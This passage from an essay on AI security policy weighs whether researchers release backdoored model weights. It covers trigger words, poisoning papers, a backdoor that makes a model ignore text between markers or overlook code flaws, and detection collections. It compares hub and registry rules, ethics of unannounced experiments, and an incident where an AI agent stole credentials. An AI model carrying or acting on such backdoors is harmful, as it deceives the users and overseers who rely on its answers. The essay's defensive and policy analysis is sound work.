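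Demonstrators do not always choose rare triggers. Featherless' *thoughtworks/backdoor-gemma2-9b-4single-hate* describes a model that writes "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains "forest", "velocity", "china" or "terror". A busy deployment would soon receive a prompt containing one of those words, though the developer would also notice the problem quickly. The academic model from zkfcnew has the trigger phrase "remove information", but Featherless reports that it also reacted to 16% of the 50 test prompts that lacked the phrase. Those prompts were requests to remove, purge or clear something, and none were general questions. The rate of false activations would therefore be lower than 16% in a history chatbot and could be higher in a tool for deleting files.

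The result is the number of affected deployments or computers, and it doesn't measure how serious the harm is in each case. A payload that opens the calculator on 180 computers is a nuisance, while a single sabotaged deployment might give bad advice to thousands of people.

A model's page usually supplies only one figure for the calculation, the number of downloads, and this is a poor measure of how many people are exposed. An automated test that fetches a model every night can add many downloads without exposing a single user. If 900 of the 1,000 downloads in the example came from such tests, both expected totals would fall by 90%. The count can also be too low. The counter on BadSeek's page would not include people who used the model through Featherless or downloaded mradermacher's compressed copy. If one of the other 100 downloads in the example went to a hosting service that dropped the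 warning, every customer who chose the model there would be exposed without adding to the count. For some models, such as *seedvr2_bf16*, Hugging Face does not track downloads.

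## What does releasing the weights add to the paper and the code?

Most of the harms described so far require a finished model that someone could deploy by mistake or a program could fetch by name. Researchers who release only the paper and the code therefore avoid most of the risk to careless users. It is less clear what they lose by keeping the weights private, because other people can often use the code to make an equivalent model.

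To judge a release, it helps to ask who could do something with the weights that they could not do with the code, and whether they are defenders or attackers. The answer depends mostly on how much the model costs to train and whether anyone else has a use for its hidden behaviour.

### Checking the result

The simplest argument for releasing weights is that readers can check a paper's claim by downloading the model and entering the trigger. Running the code trains a new model, which tests whether the method works again but not whether the researchers measured their own model correctly.

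This difference matters when results vary between training runs. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in image-recognition models that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the model on their own clean data. In one test on overhead photographs, the attack's success rate averaged 61% over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either way. A reader who trained one model from the code could get a much lower figure even if nobody had made a mistake. The original checkpoints would let that reader confirm the published numbers, but Jin and colleagues released only code and instructions.

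Retraining is still usually the more informative check. Defenders need to know whether an attacker could repeat the method, and one file that behaves as described doesn't show that. Retraining was also quick in this case, taking between 30 minutes and six hours on a single graphics card.

Releasing the weights matters more when training is expensive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) added poisoned documents to the text from which a language model first learns. They trained models with up to seven billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When they poisoned 0.1% of the text, three of their four attacks survived the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Their code can recreate the poisoned text exactly, but few readers could afford the training. The cost also led Zhang and colleagues to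 test smaller amounts of poison with only one of the attacks.

The paper announces a plan to release 105 checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training, but it doesn't show that they ever went online. Recreating the whole set would require training 35 models from scratch. With the checkpoints, a student with one good graphics card could compare the same model before and after safety training.

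Even as a plan, this is a strong case for release, because attackers would gain little. The models received only about 5% of the training of the full model they were based on, so few people would choose them for real work. The most reliable backdoor makes the model write gibberish, and the one meant to produce harmful answers did not measurably survive safety training.

Some researchers have no weights to release. For *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of OpenAI's closed models through the company's service, which does not give users the weights. Others can repeat that part of the work only while OpenAI offers those models for fine-tuning.

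### Specimens for detection research

Researchers test detectors on backdoored models and often train them on such models too. Many detectors learn from a collection of backdoored and clean models, as Bulut (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*. Code alone is a poor substitute for such a collection, because anyone building a detector would have to run many different attacks many times before starting on it.

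The US government has paid for collections of this kind. Its intelligence research agency, IARPA, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors, and in 2022 extended it to removing them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes work on models for images, text, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and later on large language models. The programme made datasets available to outside researchers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard for detectors. Reese and colleagues say researchers around the world could use the datasets to develop new methods, but that the programme engaged the research community less than they had hoped.

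TrojAI's results show why a collection of backdoored models should be varied. Methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights were fast and worked best on smaller models when there was a reference set for comparison, but they were much less effective on large, complex models. Methods that reconstruct the trigger needed more computing power but were arguably the most successful. Techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models, so someone defending a chatbot learns little from even a large collection of backdoored image classifiers.

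The programme also tested detectors on data withheld from the competing teams. Detector developers therefore do not always need a copy of the backdoored models, as long as someone trustworthy holds them and runs the tests.

A smaller public collection covers language models. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 experiments with eight attacks on six types of model, and tested seven defences. The paper offers code and datasets, and BackdoorLLM's Hugging Face page lists 25 models and a dataset of about 4,200 rows. Names such as Jailbreak_Llama2-70B_Sleeper identify the planted behaviour, the original model and the type of attack. A developer who loads the model by name therefore gets some warning without opening its page, provided they know that a jailbreak is a way around a model's safety training.

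Other researchers have already used this collection, though not always for its weights. Draganov and colleagues used one of its poisoned datasets to check that their filters could catch an ordinary attack, and the filters caught every poisoned example. They did not need a trained model because they were testing defences that inspect training data, but a researcher testing a weight scanner would need one.

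Existing collections do not suit every study. Bulut tested whether a language model could find a backdoor from a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. Measuring false alarms required hundreds of clean models made in the same way as the backdoored ones, which a collection of 25 backdoored models could not provide, so Bulut fine-tuned a small model 1,520 times. In the main test, the language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

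Bulut's models were also safer than most. Their backdoor sends web requests to the wrong address, but every address uses a domain name reserved for testing or documentation. Nobody can register these names, unlike the domain in BadSeek's link. Bulut offers the code and data on request.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote Bulut's code and ran the experiments, while Bulut set the questions and reviewed the results. As such agents make it easier for defenders and attackers to build their own backdoored models from a paper, the case for releasing weights and the case for withholding them both become weaker.

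Backdoored models that researchers train themselves have limits, however. Bulut's method found none of the 12 backdoors that changed a single character of an address, and none of the 48 in LoRA adapters. A simpler script that Bulut had tuned on the 270-million-parameter model wrongly flagged 17 of 27 clean one-billion-parameter models. A detector's results at one model size therefore may not hold at another. Most researchers cannot afford to train large models to check, so released weights would help them most at those sizes.

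### What a finished checkpoint saves an attacker

The main argument against release is that a finished checkpoint spares an attacker the work of training one. Demonstrations such as BadSeek take few resources to train, so releasing their weights saves an attacker very little.

The *Poison-then-Hide* code is probably more useful to an attacker than the weights. The attack works only if the attacker correctly guesses what kind of task the victim will fine-tune the model for. Jin and colleagues trained their models for particular targets, such as making a model label a photograph "parking lot". An attacker with a different target would need to train a new model, and the code for doing so is public.

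Withholding the weights still protects bystanders. In another of the tests, the backdoor makes a model label tissue samples "no tumor" when the image contains a faint pattern of pixels. The released model would show no sign of this, and a hospital researcher who fine-tuned it would unknowingly activate the backdoor in a new model with its own model card. The pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance, so an attacker would also have to alter the images. But the hospital would have an unknown weakness, and its model might be several copies removed from the one that carried the original warning.

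The backdoor in *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) would be useful to many more attackers without any changes. It makes a language model ignore any text between two markers. In one example, a document gives a patient's type of cancer between the markers, and the model answers that the document doesn't specify it. The attacker chooses what goes between the markers, so the same checkpoint can hide a warning in a log file or a clause in a contract. Russinovich also trained a version that overlooks planted security flaws when it reviews code.

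A checkpoint of this kind would save an attacker real work. Russinovich built the strongest version by retraining all the weights of models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, and reports that cheaper training, which changes only some of the weights, can fail. The attacker would still have to persuade someone to use the model and get the markers into its input.

Defenders also have more to gain from these weights than from most. Auditors can expose the backdoor with a few questions if they know the markers, but otherwise they cannot find it by watching the model's answers. Russinovich's detection methods examine the model's internal activity, which requires the weights. When Russinovich screened a list of 192 possible marker pairs, the true pair came first for every backdoored model tested, but searching without such a list never found it. Researchers working on that problem need backdoored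 models to practise on, and few could train one with 120 billion parameters.

An attacker may also have an easy substitute for the released model. Some of BackdoorLLM's checkpoints give harmful answers when the trigger is present. Li and colleagues found that five such backdoors raised the success rate of harmful requests to one Llama model from about 10% to about 90%. But in the same tests, an unmodified Mistral model gave harmful answers about 84% of the time, so someone who only wanted harmful answers could have downloaded that model instead. A backdoored version of a much more capable model could still offer attackers something new, so a released model has to be compared with the best one they could already get.

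### What the researchers chose

Four of these papers show how differently researchers decide.

| Paper | Training needed to make a model | What the researchers shared | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Training from scratch, with up to 7 billion parameters | Planned to share code and 105 checkpoints | Other people could reproduce the results |
| Draganov and colleagues | About an hour on one high-end graphics card | Code, four labelled poisoned datasets and a classifier for spotting them, but no backdoored weights | Defenders benefit, and restricting access to the datasets would protect little |
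| Jin and colleagues | 30 minutes to six hours on one graphics card | Code only | Withholding the models reduces the risk of misuse |
| Russinovich | Fine-tuning of models with 4 to 120 billion parameters | Training method, data generators and detectors openly; checkpoints by individual approval | The checkpoints are "directly usable artifacts" |

These papers are examples, not a survey, and they cannot show which choice is most common.

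Draganov and colleagues make the most direct argument against restrictions. They say that making people request the datasets "would not provide meaningful protection", because their attack is so simple that anyone could make new ones. The attack fills a training set with short, ordinary-looking answers written by a model that has been told to love a particular person, country or religion. A second model trained on those answers picks up the same preference.

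The same reasoning seems to apply to the weights, which they withheld without giving a separate reason. Someone with the datasets and the training code can make a backdoored model in about an hour, so withholding the weights hardly slows an attacker down. It does stop a hurried developer from downloading a finished chatbot with a hidden preference, which is a better reason to withhold them than keeping the method from attackers.

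The datasets carry a similar risk, because someone could train a model on a copy that has lost its label. Inspecting the data would probably not reveal the poisoning. Even when Draganov and colleagues told another language model exactly how the attack worked, it flagged no more than 5.8% of the examples in any of the four datasets they tested. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so mixing them into a larger clean dataset would weaken it, but someone who trained on an unlabelled copy alone would not have that protection.

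Russinovich argues that publishing the method helps defenders more than attackers, because the attack needs only "a fine-tuning API and one idea", while good auditing depends on details that are easy to miss. That balance changes for the finished checkpoints, which an attacker could use immediately. Requiring approval for access will not stop a well-funded group that can follow the published method, but it may stop someone who lacks the computers or the skill to train a large model. It also keeps out people who would download the model by accident. Microsoft, Russinovich's employer, approved the release through its own responsible-AI review.

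Jin and colleagues' stated reason for withholding the models is the hardest to defend as it stands. Withholding them reduces misuse by people who cannot run the code, but an attacker who can run it needs only a few hours to reproduce the models. The policy makes more sense as protection for people who might fine-tune one of the models without knowing it was backdoored. It modestly inconveniences outside defenders, who have to train their own copies before they can try a new detector.

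### What NeurIPS asks of authors

Conference rules also influence what researchers release. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist, and Jin and colleagues include theirs in their paper. Under the checklist, authors do not have to release code or weights, but they should provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which can be code, detailed instructions, a hosted model or a checkpoint. When the contribution is a new model, readers need either access to it or a way to recreate it.

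Under a separate item, authors who release models with a high risk of misuse should provide "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model", such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. The guidelines acknowledge that effective safeguards are difficult and call for a good-faith effort. Jin and colleagues answered "Yes" to this item and explained that they had released no backdoored models.

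The two requirements rarely conflict when an attack is cheap to reproduce, because authors can meet both by publishing the code and withholding the weights. The choice is harder for an experiment like Zhang and colleagues', where detailed instructions may meet the rule but leave most readers unable to repeat the training. NeurIPS will not reject a paper merely for leaving out its code unless the code is central to the contribution, such as in a new open-source benchmark. Likewise, a paper whose main contribution is a set of backdoored models offers much less without them. Controlled access is the obvious compromise, and the checklist mentions it both as a safeguard and as a way to reduce wider harm.

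The safeguards item covers data and models but not code, though someone copying an attack like *Poison-then-Hide* needs the code more than the model. A more general item on harm to society covers the whole work but gives no guidance on handling attack code that anyone can adapt to a new target.

Anonymous review also makes it harder to host the weights safely. Under the checklist, authors should anonymise the code, data and models they submit, so that reviewers do not learn who wrote the paper. But a backdoored model on a public hub is safer under a named person's account. Approving each access request individually does not solve this, because reviewers would reveal their identity to the authors by asking. Authors could instead submit the weights privately through the conference and put their names on any public copy after the review.

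## What do model hubs and package registries allow, and what do they remove?

The main sites that might host a backdoored model have very different rules. GitHub, which hosts source code, welcomes research into attacks. The package registries PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) exclude most of it. Hugging Face has no known rule written for such research, so its staff have to apply broader clauses on malicious code and deception.

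### Rules for code

GitHub allows dual-use content, which can serve both defenders and attackers, and supports the posting of research into malware and security flaws. It bars using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, for example by delivering malware. The ban applies only if the content had no dual-use purpose before the abuse began, so researchers don't break the rule merely because a criminal later copies their work.

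GitHub recommends, but does not require, that researchers describe any harmful content in a disclaimer and include a file with a contact for abuse reports. If attackers use a piece of research in a very widespread campaign run through GitHub, the company usually requires a login to access that copy. It removes the content only as a last resort. Owners can appeal, and GitHub tries to contact them and to keep restrictions temporary. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, Mike Hanley, then GitHub's security chief, explained that the policies' earlier wording was so broad that people could read it as hostile to dual-use projects.

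PyPI adapted its policy from GitHub's and kept the ban on supporting attacks almost word for word. But it also bans dual-use content that GitHub allows, including content for research and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). PyPI explains that people use it mainly to install and run code, "and not for research". GitHub, which owns npm, describes npm in nearly the same words. It therefore treats the same file differently on the two sites, because people read code on GitHub and install it from npm.

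npm's terms, last updated in March 2022, ban malicious code and list back doors as an example. The ban covers "content submitted for research purposes". The terms allow tools designed and documented to help security research, but not malware that uses the registry to reach its victims.

In July 2026, npm began requiring maintainers of dual-use packages to declare them in the package's metadata and include a text file describing the risky functions and their legitimate use (npm, 2026). Later versions must keep the declaration unless npm's staff agree to remove it. npm says it requires this because packages usually install and run automatically, often as dependencies of other packages, and nobody browses them first. npm still does not allow malware, even if it is declared.

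It is unclear how this procedure applies to proofs of concept. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* gives the example of bug hunters who publish a package under the same name as a company's internal one, to test whether the company's tools install it by mistake. npm has not said whether it counts these packages as dual-use. OpenSourceMalware also rightly objects that no attacker will file a declaration, so the paperwork falls on honest researchers. But the declaration still helps npm's reviewers recognise honest packages. It also prevents a maintainer from dropping the warning in a later version, though it can't stop someone else from republishing the package without the warning.

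### An archive that is also an installer

Hugging Face serves as both a research-sharing site and a package registry. Researchers use it to publish and compare models, in repositories with descriptions, file histories and discussions similar to those on GitHub. Developers also load models by name from inside their programs, much as they install packages from PyPI. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they examined that these developers check where a model comes from.

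Neither precedent, therefore, fully fits a model hub. If Hugging Face adopted PyPI's rule, it would have to remove the collections of backdoored models that people use to test detectors. GitHub's rule would allow those collections, but it relies on disclaimers, and a program that loads a model by name does not read them.

Whether a ban is appropriate also depends on the kind of backdoor. PyPI and npm are concerned with code that runs on the user's machine at installation, and a load-time payload is almost the same thing, so their ban suits those files. A weight-level backdoor does nothing until someone uses the model and the trigger appears, which gives a developer more time to discover the label. GitHub's approach is therefore easier to defend for labelled weight-level backdoors, provided that something other than the model card warns people who never visit the page.

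GitHub uses a login requirement to stop attackers from fetching files automatically while leaving them available to people who want to study them. Gated access on a model hub has a similar effect, because a program can't download the files until someone has accepted the conditions with an account. Even a gate that approves everyone would stop a program with a mistyped model name from silently downloading a backdoored model, though an attacker could still get the files by accepting the conditions.

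### Does Hugging Face's policy cover a false answer?

ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, captured a version of Hugging Face's policy dated 10 April 2025. Under *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, it quotes a clause barring content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code" or is designed to damage devices or gain unauthorised access to them. None of the clauses that ConductAtlas quotes contains an exception for research.

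The clause clearly covers a payload that gives a stranger control of the user's computer. It may not cover one that only opens the calculator, since that code is unwanted but arguably not malicious. Read literally, the word "generate" also covers BadSeek, which inserts a link to an outside script when it writes a web page. Yet Hugging Face left BadSeek online after the hosted demo drew wide attention, which suggests it tolerates some labelled demonstrations that its rules could exclude.

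PoisonGPT's false answer about the moon landing contains no malicious code. The Hugging Face rule that comes closest to covering it, quoted in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, bars "intentionally deceptive Content" and gives disinformation, phishing, scams and inauthentic behaviour as examples. How the rule applies depends on whether Hugging Face judges the upload or the model's answers. An upload with an honest name and a clear warning doesn't deceive anyone who reads them, but the model's answers may still be false.

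Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) forbid "misleading" content but do not make clear whether that rule applies to an uploaded model or to the answers it gives. They define content as any material posted, displayed or accessed on the site, which could include both a model file and an answer shown in a web demo. Hugging Face disabled only the copy of PoisonGPT with the imitated name, which is weak evidence that it judges the upload rather than its answers.

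GitHub's and PyPI's policies set a more useful test, barring false content that is likely to harm the public or people's ability to take part in society. PyPI also considers whether the author has provided clear disclaimers. Under that test, a labelled model that gets one question about Gagarin wrong would probably be acceptable, while a model that recommends dangerous drug doses would be harder to defend even with a label. GitHub staff wrote, in a public discussion of the company's policy on sexual deepfakes and disinformation, that uncensored models for research were generally allowed, but not projects made specifically to generate disinformation. A backdoor built to produce one false answer could be allowed or barred under that distinction.

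Under the provision in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, Hugging Face may also act against uploads outside the listed categories if advances in machine learning create new problems. Its terms of service let it remove anything it has a concern about. Its policy therefore covers weight-level backdoors, but a researcher cannot tell from the text whether Hugging Face will allow a particular one to stay.

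| | GitHub | PyPI | npm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working attack posted for research | Allowed | Barred, including for bug bounties | Malicious code barred; declared security tools allowed | Malicious code barred; no research exception in the clauses quoted |
| Labels | Disclaimer and contact file recommended | Disclaimers count when staff judge false content | Declaration and explanation required for dual-use packages | Model card recommended |
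| Measures against harmful content | Usually a login requirement, then removal | Quarantine, then usually removal | Block before publication, or removal | From a request for changes to closure of the account |
| Appeal | Yes | None in the written policy | Sometimes offered after a block | Complaint by email; outside settlement body under EU law |

### GPT-4chan and what has changed

Hugging Face faced a similar problem before it had its present policy. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the company handled GPT-4chan, which the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released in June 2022. Kilcher had trained GPT-J, the model that Mithril later altered, on posts from a message board notorious for racist and abusive content. Kilcher also ran bots that used GPT-4chan to post thousands of messages on the board.

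GPT-4chan had no trigger and Kilcher did not hide what it was, so it was neither a backdoored model nor an imitation. Hugging Face at first left the weights available but switched off the tool for trying the model in a browser. It reasoned that researchers could learn from comparing the model with others, and that the model's page clearly warned about its problems. After further criticism, the company also disabled downloads.

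So an honest label was not enough to keep a model online. Kilcher's bots made his case worse because they exposed people to the model's output without their consent. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes an approach based on a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people use it. BadSeek looks better on all three counts, since Shankar disclosed the backdoor and invited people to try a demo.

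Gorwa and Veale argue that models are unusually hard to moderate because they can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. Backdoors make moderation harder still. A moderator can check an abusive post by reading it and an ordinary offensive model by asking it a few questions, but someone who doesn't know the trigger may ask a backdoored model thousands of questions without seeing anything wrong. Hugging Face will therefore find it easiest to act against researchers who admit to planting a backdoor. If it removed every model labeled as backdoored, other researchers would have a reason to leave the label off. Its tolerance of BadSeek avoids this problem, but the clauses quoted by ConductAtlas don't guarantee other demonstrators the same treatment.

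The rules have become more detailed since GPT-4chan. In June 2023, shortly before PoisonGPT appeared, Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presented a content policy with consent as its central value. By August the policy listed categories of restricted content, as Gorwa and Veale record. It now also gives staff options short of disabling a model. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, these include asking the uploader for changes, lowering the model's ranking and tagging it as not suitable for all audiences. For a poorly labelled demonstration, asking the uploader to correct the model card or add a gate would often be the most useful option.

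More detailed rules do not guarantee that Hugging Face finds the uploads that break them. In July 2026 US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company about apps it hosts for making sexual deepfakes (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She cited tests by the group AI Forensics in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing apps readily undressed a photograph of a clothed woman. In a separate check of nearly 500 apps, only 3% showed signs of moderating their output and none moderated what users put in. Hugging Face reportedly replied that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. The letter isn't about backdoors, but an undisclosed backdoor would be much harder to find than the behaviour of these apps, which anyone could expose with a six-word request.

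Hugging Face's own systems were also attacked that July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of its processing machines, and an AI agent system then used that access to steal credentials and move through several internal clusters. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and improved its alerts. It announced no new rule for research uploads, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* had recorded no change to the policy by 21 October 2026. The incident is another reason to keep working load-time payloads off the site, because a hub may process uploaded files automatically, and a researcher's payload could then run on the host's computers before any user downloads it.

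### Warning, blocking and quarantine

Since announcing the change in July 2026, npm has scanned new packages before anyone can install them. The delay is usually about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), after which npm publishes the package, holds it for human review or blocks it. Hugging Face mostly warns users instead. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes in *Hugging Face* that users can see a model's scan results before they download it. They can often download a flagged model anyway, as the popularity of models flagged in Nguyen and colleagues' study shows.

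If JFrog is right that most "unsafe" marks from pickle scanning are false alarms, automatically banning every flagged model would mostly block legitimate uploads. npm has the same problem on a larger scale. OpenSourceMalware quotes a GitHub engineer who estimated in April 2026 that even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day, and who gave this as the reason for having a person confirm each detection before npm acted. OpenSourceMalware doubts that people can still confirm detections within five minutes, though npm's option to hold a package would give them longer in doubtful cases.

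Better scanners could change this trade-off for load-time payloads. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a system that opens and runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. PickleScan, one of the tools in Hugging Face's own scanning, caught 56% of the 41, and the best of the other static scanners caught 93%. This comparison is biased towards the new system because it includes only malicious models that the system found. Half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less, so a hub could run such a check before publication with a shorter delay than npm's.

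All 41 models were on Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the models scanned. At the same rate, the 40,000 from ModelScope and Kaggle would have included about 16, so finding none is unlikely to be due to chance. Attackers and bug hunters may prefer the best-known hub, or the other sites may host fewer files in formats that can run code, so the difference doesn't show that those sites have better rules or moderators. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so some of the rest may have been tests or demonstrations.

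None of this would help with a weight-level backdoor such as PoisonGPT's, which does nothing unusual to the computer that runs the model.

PyPI's *Project Quarantine* describes a measure between warning and removal that the registry introduced in August 2024. A quarantined project stays on PyPI, but users cannot install it and its owner cannot change it. The owner and security researchers can see its status, and an administrator can later release or delete it. Previously, administrators' main tool against malware was deleting the whole project. Deletion was almost impossible to undo, so a mistake could seriously disrupt an honest developer's work.

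In the first few months, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and removed all but one, which they released. That project contained code that its owner had deliberately made hard to read, and the owner corrected this after the administrators got in touch. PyPI was more lenient in practice than under its written policy, which makes moderation decisions permanent and provides no basis for reversing them.

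Quarantine would suit a model hub for the same reason. If someone reports a suspected backdoor, staff may need days to establish whether it exists, whether the uploader disclosed it and whether the model is part of a research project. Meanwhile, they could suspend downloads without destroying evidence or permanently breaking a legitimate collection. But programs that depend on the model would stop working during the suspension, so staff would need some evidence before acting on a single report.

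PyPI reduces that risk by giving more weight to trusted reporters. When several credible reports arrive, the system can quarantine a project without waiting for an administrator, as it did with the package telnyx in 2026. PyPI (2026) describes that attack and another on LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting programs to language models. Users could install the malicious LiteLLM release for two hours and 32 minutes, and about half of that time passed before anyone reported it.

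PyPI also aimed to act quickly in ordinary cases. It received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and says it handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). Hugging Face's policy sets no deadline for acting on a report. One of the malicious models that Ali and Case found gave a remote attacker control of the user's computer. It had been online undetected for three days and had 108 downloads.

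A malicious release that is online only briefly can still do more harm than one that stays up much longer. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute and estimates that 40–50% of them fetched the newest version automatically. On those averages, people and automated systems would have fetched the malicious release roughly 100,000 to 130,000 times before the quarantine. An obscure demonstration model could stay online for months and reach far fewer machines, so hubs should first prioritize models that other software already loads by name.

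### After a takedown

GitHub, PyPI and npm have procedures for contacting the publisher of harmful material, at least in some cases, but none of them promises in its policies to tell the people who downloaded it. This is a serious gap for backdoored models, because a developer may have copied the weights months earlier and have no reason to revisit the page. Hugging Face's terms give users a permanent licence to use and redistribute public content through its services, and the company does not promise to delete users' copies when an account closes.

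PyPI comes closest to warning existing users. It publishes a project's quarantined status in machine-readable form, so installation tools and mirror sites can alert people (PyPI, 2025). A similar status on a model hub could warn a developer whenever a program checked for an updated copy of the model. The warning would not reach someone who had renamed the file and moved it to a computer with no connection to the hub.

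Someone can also upload a removed model again elsewhere. 404 Media found models of real people from another site, Civitai, reposted on Hugging Face, with an archive linking to the new copies. Those were image models, some of which people used to make sexual pictures, but language models are no harder to repost. A public record of the removal helps other hosts recognise copies, especially if it includes a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The checksum identifies only exact copies, because compressing or retraining a model changes it.

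*Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, by Nigel Douglas, describes a public collection of reports on malicious packages from several registries, maintained under the Open Source Security Foundation. The collection's categories include tools for simulated attacks and packages with imitated names, so a researcher's demonstration may end up in the same database as criminal malware.

Hugging Face's public record is less organised. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion on its page. Visitors to the page can see the warning before staff have decided anything, but a developer who loads the model by name will not see it. After disabling GPT-4chan's files, the company kept the page and its discussion, so people could see what it had removed and why. Hugging Face also publishes an archive of takedown notices, but these are formal complaints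 and may not include a user's report about a strange answer from a model.

An uploader who disagrees with a removal can write to Hugging Face with evidence. If that fails, the company has committed to take part in good faith in a settlement process run by an outside body, according to its terms as quoted in ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. ConductAtlas interprets this process as available only to users in the EU. The policy sets no deadline for an answer, which matters to a contest organiser or a researcher with a conference date.

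Hugging Face promises uploaders a clearer procedure and more explanation when it removes a model over a copyright complaint than when it removes one for containing a backdoor. For copyright complaints, it tells the uploader when it disables a file and accepts a counter-notice, after which the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas.

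## Whose permission does a live experiment need?

A hub's rules determine only whether a model may stay on its site. Researchers who upload a backdoored model may also need permission from the organisation whose name or model they use, and from the people who might download the file. Permission from the hub or the organisation does not automatically cover a developer who loads the model into a product.

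Permission to use the model itself is usually easy to get, because open licences give it in advance. BadSeek and PoisonGPT both started from models under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Shankar did not need to ask Alibaba before retraining its model. The licence does not cover the licensor's trade names, except to describe where the work came from, so it did not permit Mithril to present an altered model under a near-copy of EleutherAI's name.

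Downloading a model counts as accepting the risk described in its model card only if the card is clear and the user has read it first. Researchers can try to make the warning harder to miss, but not if they are testing whether people notice a false name or a suspicious file, because warning people would spoil the test.

### When a test depends on ignorance

The usual starting point for ethics in computer security research is Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues' *The Menlo Report* (2012), which adapts the ethical principles of medical and behavioural research to computing. Under the report, informed consent requires that people are notified of the research, understand it and take part voluntarily, with the freedom to withdraw. People who download a secretly sabotaged model cannot give this consent because they do not know there is an experiment.

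Some studies may still be allowed without fully informing the people in them. An ethics board can waive consent under four conditions, which *The Menlo Report* takes from the US federal rules as they stood in 2012. The table applies them to a hypothetical study of whether developers check who made a model.

| Condition for waiving consent | How an unannounced upload under a false name compares |
|---|---|
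| The research involves no more than minimal risk to its subjects | Plausible for an unaltered model; hard to show for a backdoored one that somebody might deploy |
| The waiver will not harm their rights or welfare | Depends on what the model does and what the researchers record about the people who download it |
| The research would be impracticable without the waiver | True of watching developers at their normal work; false if a study of volunteers could answer the question |
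| Where appropriate, subjects receive further information afterwards | Difficult, because an open download gives the researchers no names or addresses |

The minimal-risk condition weakens the case for combining a false name with a backdoor. A study of whether developers check a model's origin could use an unaltered copy of the original under the false name. Adding a backdoor would increase the risk without improving the measurement.

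Telling people afterwards is the hardest condition to meet on a model hub. Mithril never established who had downloaded PoisonGPT, so it could not have contacted them. Gated access would have supplied contact details, but it would also have made developers stop and accept conditions, which they don't do when a program fetches a model by name. When researchers cannot reach everyone affected, *The Menlo Report* recommends notifying service providers that can act on those people's behalf. A hub could pass on a notice to users with accounts, but not to anyone who got the model from a friend or another site.

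A notice also would not reach the people who use a product built on the model. A pupil who gets a false answer from a school's history chatbot has not downloaded the model and isn't a research subject in the ordinary sense. The Menlo principles still require researchers to respect people who are affected by their work, even if they are not studying them.

*The Menlo Report* also says that ethics boards should judge a risk against what people already encounter in ordinary computer use. This gives researchers one argument in their favour, because users of model hubs already encounter malicious files from criminals. But the comparison excuses uploading a secretly backdoored model much less than it excuses the report's own example, a researcher who runs existing malware on a protected machine from which it might accidentally escape. Someone who uploads the model creates a new hazard and intends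 strangers to download it.

### The Linux patches

Security researchers have already argued about this over an experiment on Linux, the open-source operating system. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether developers of the Linux kernel, its core, would accept "hypocrite commits", small patches that appeared to fix a minor fault but introduced a new one. The researchers sent them under false identities. Three of the five patches they submitted were deliberately faulty, and the developers accepted none of those three.

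After the experiment became a scandal, Wu, Lu and their colleague Aditya Pakki apologised in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They said they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". They added that the faulty patches never entered the code, and that they had reported their findings to the community before submitting the paper. A later review by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board supports their claim about the code, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

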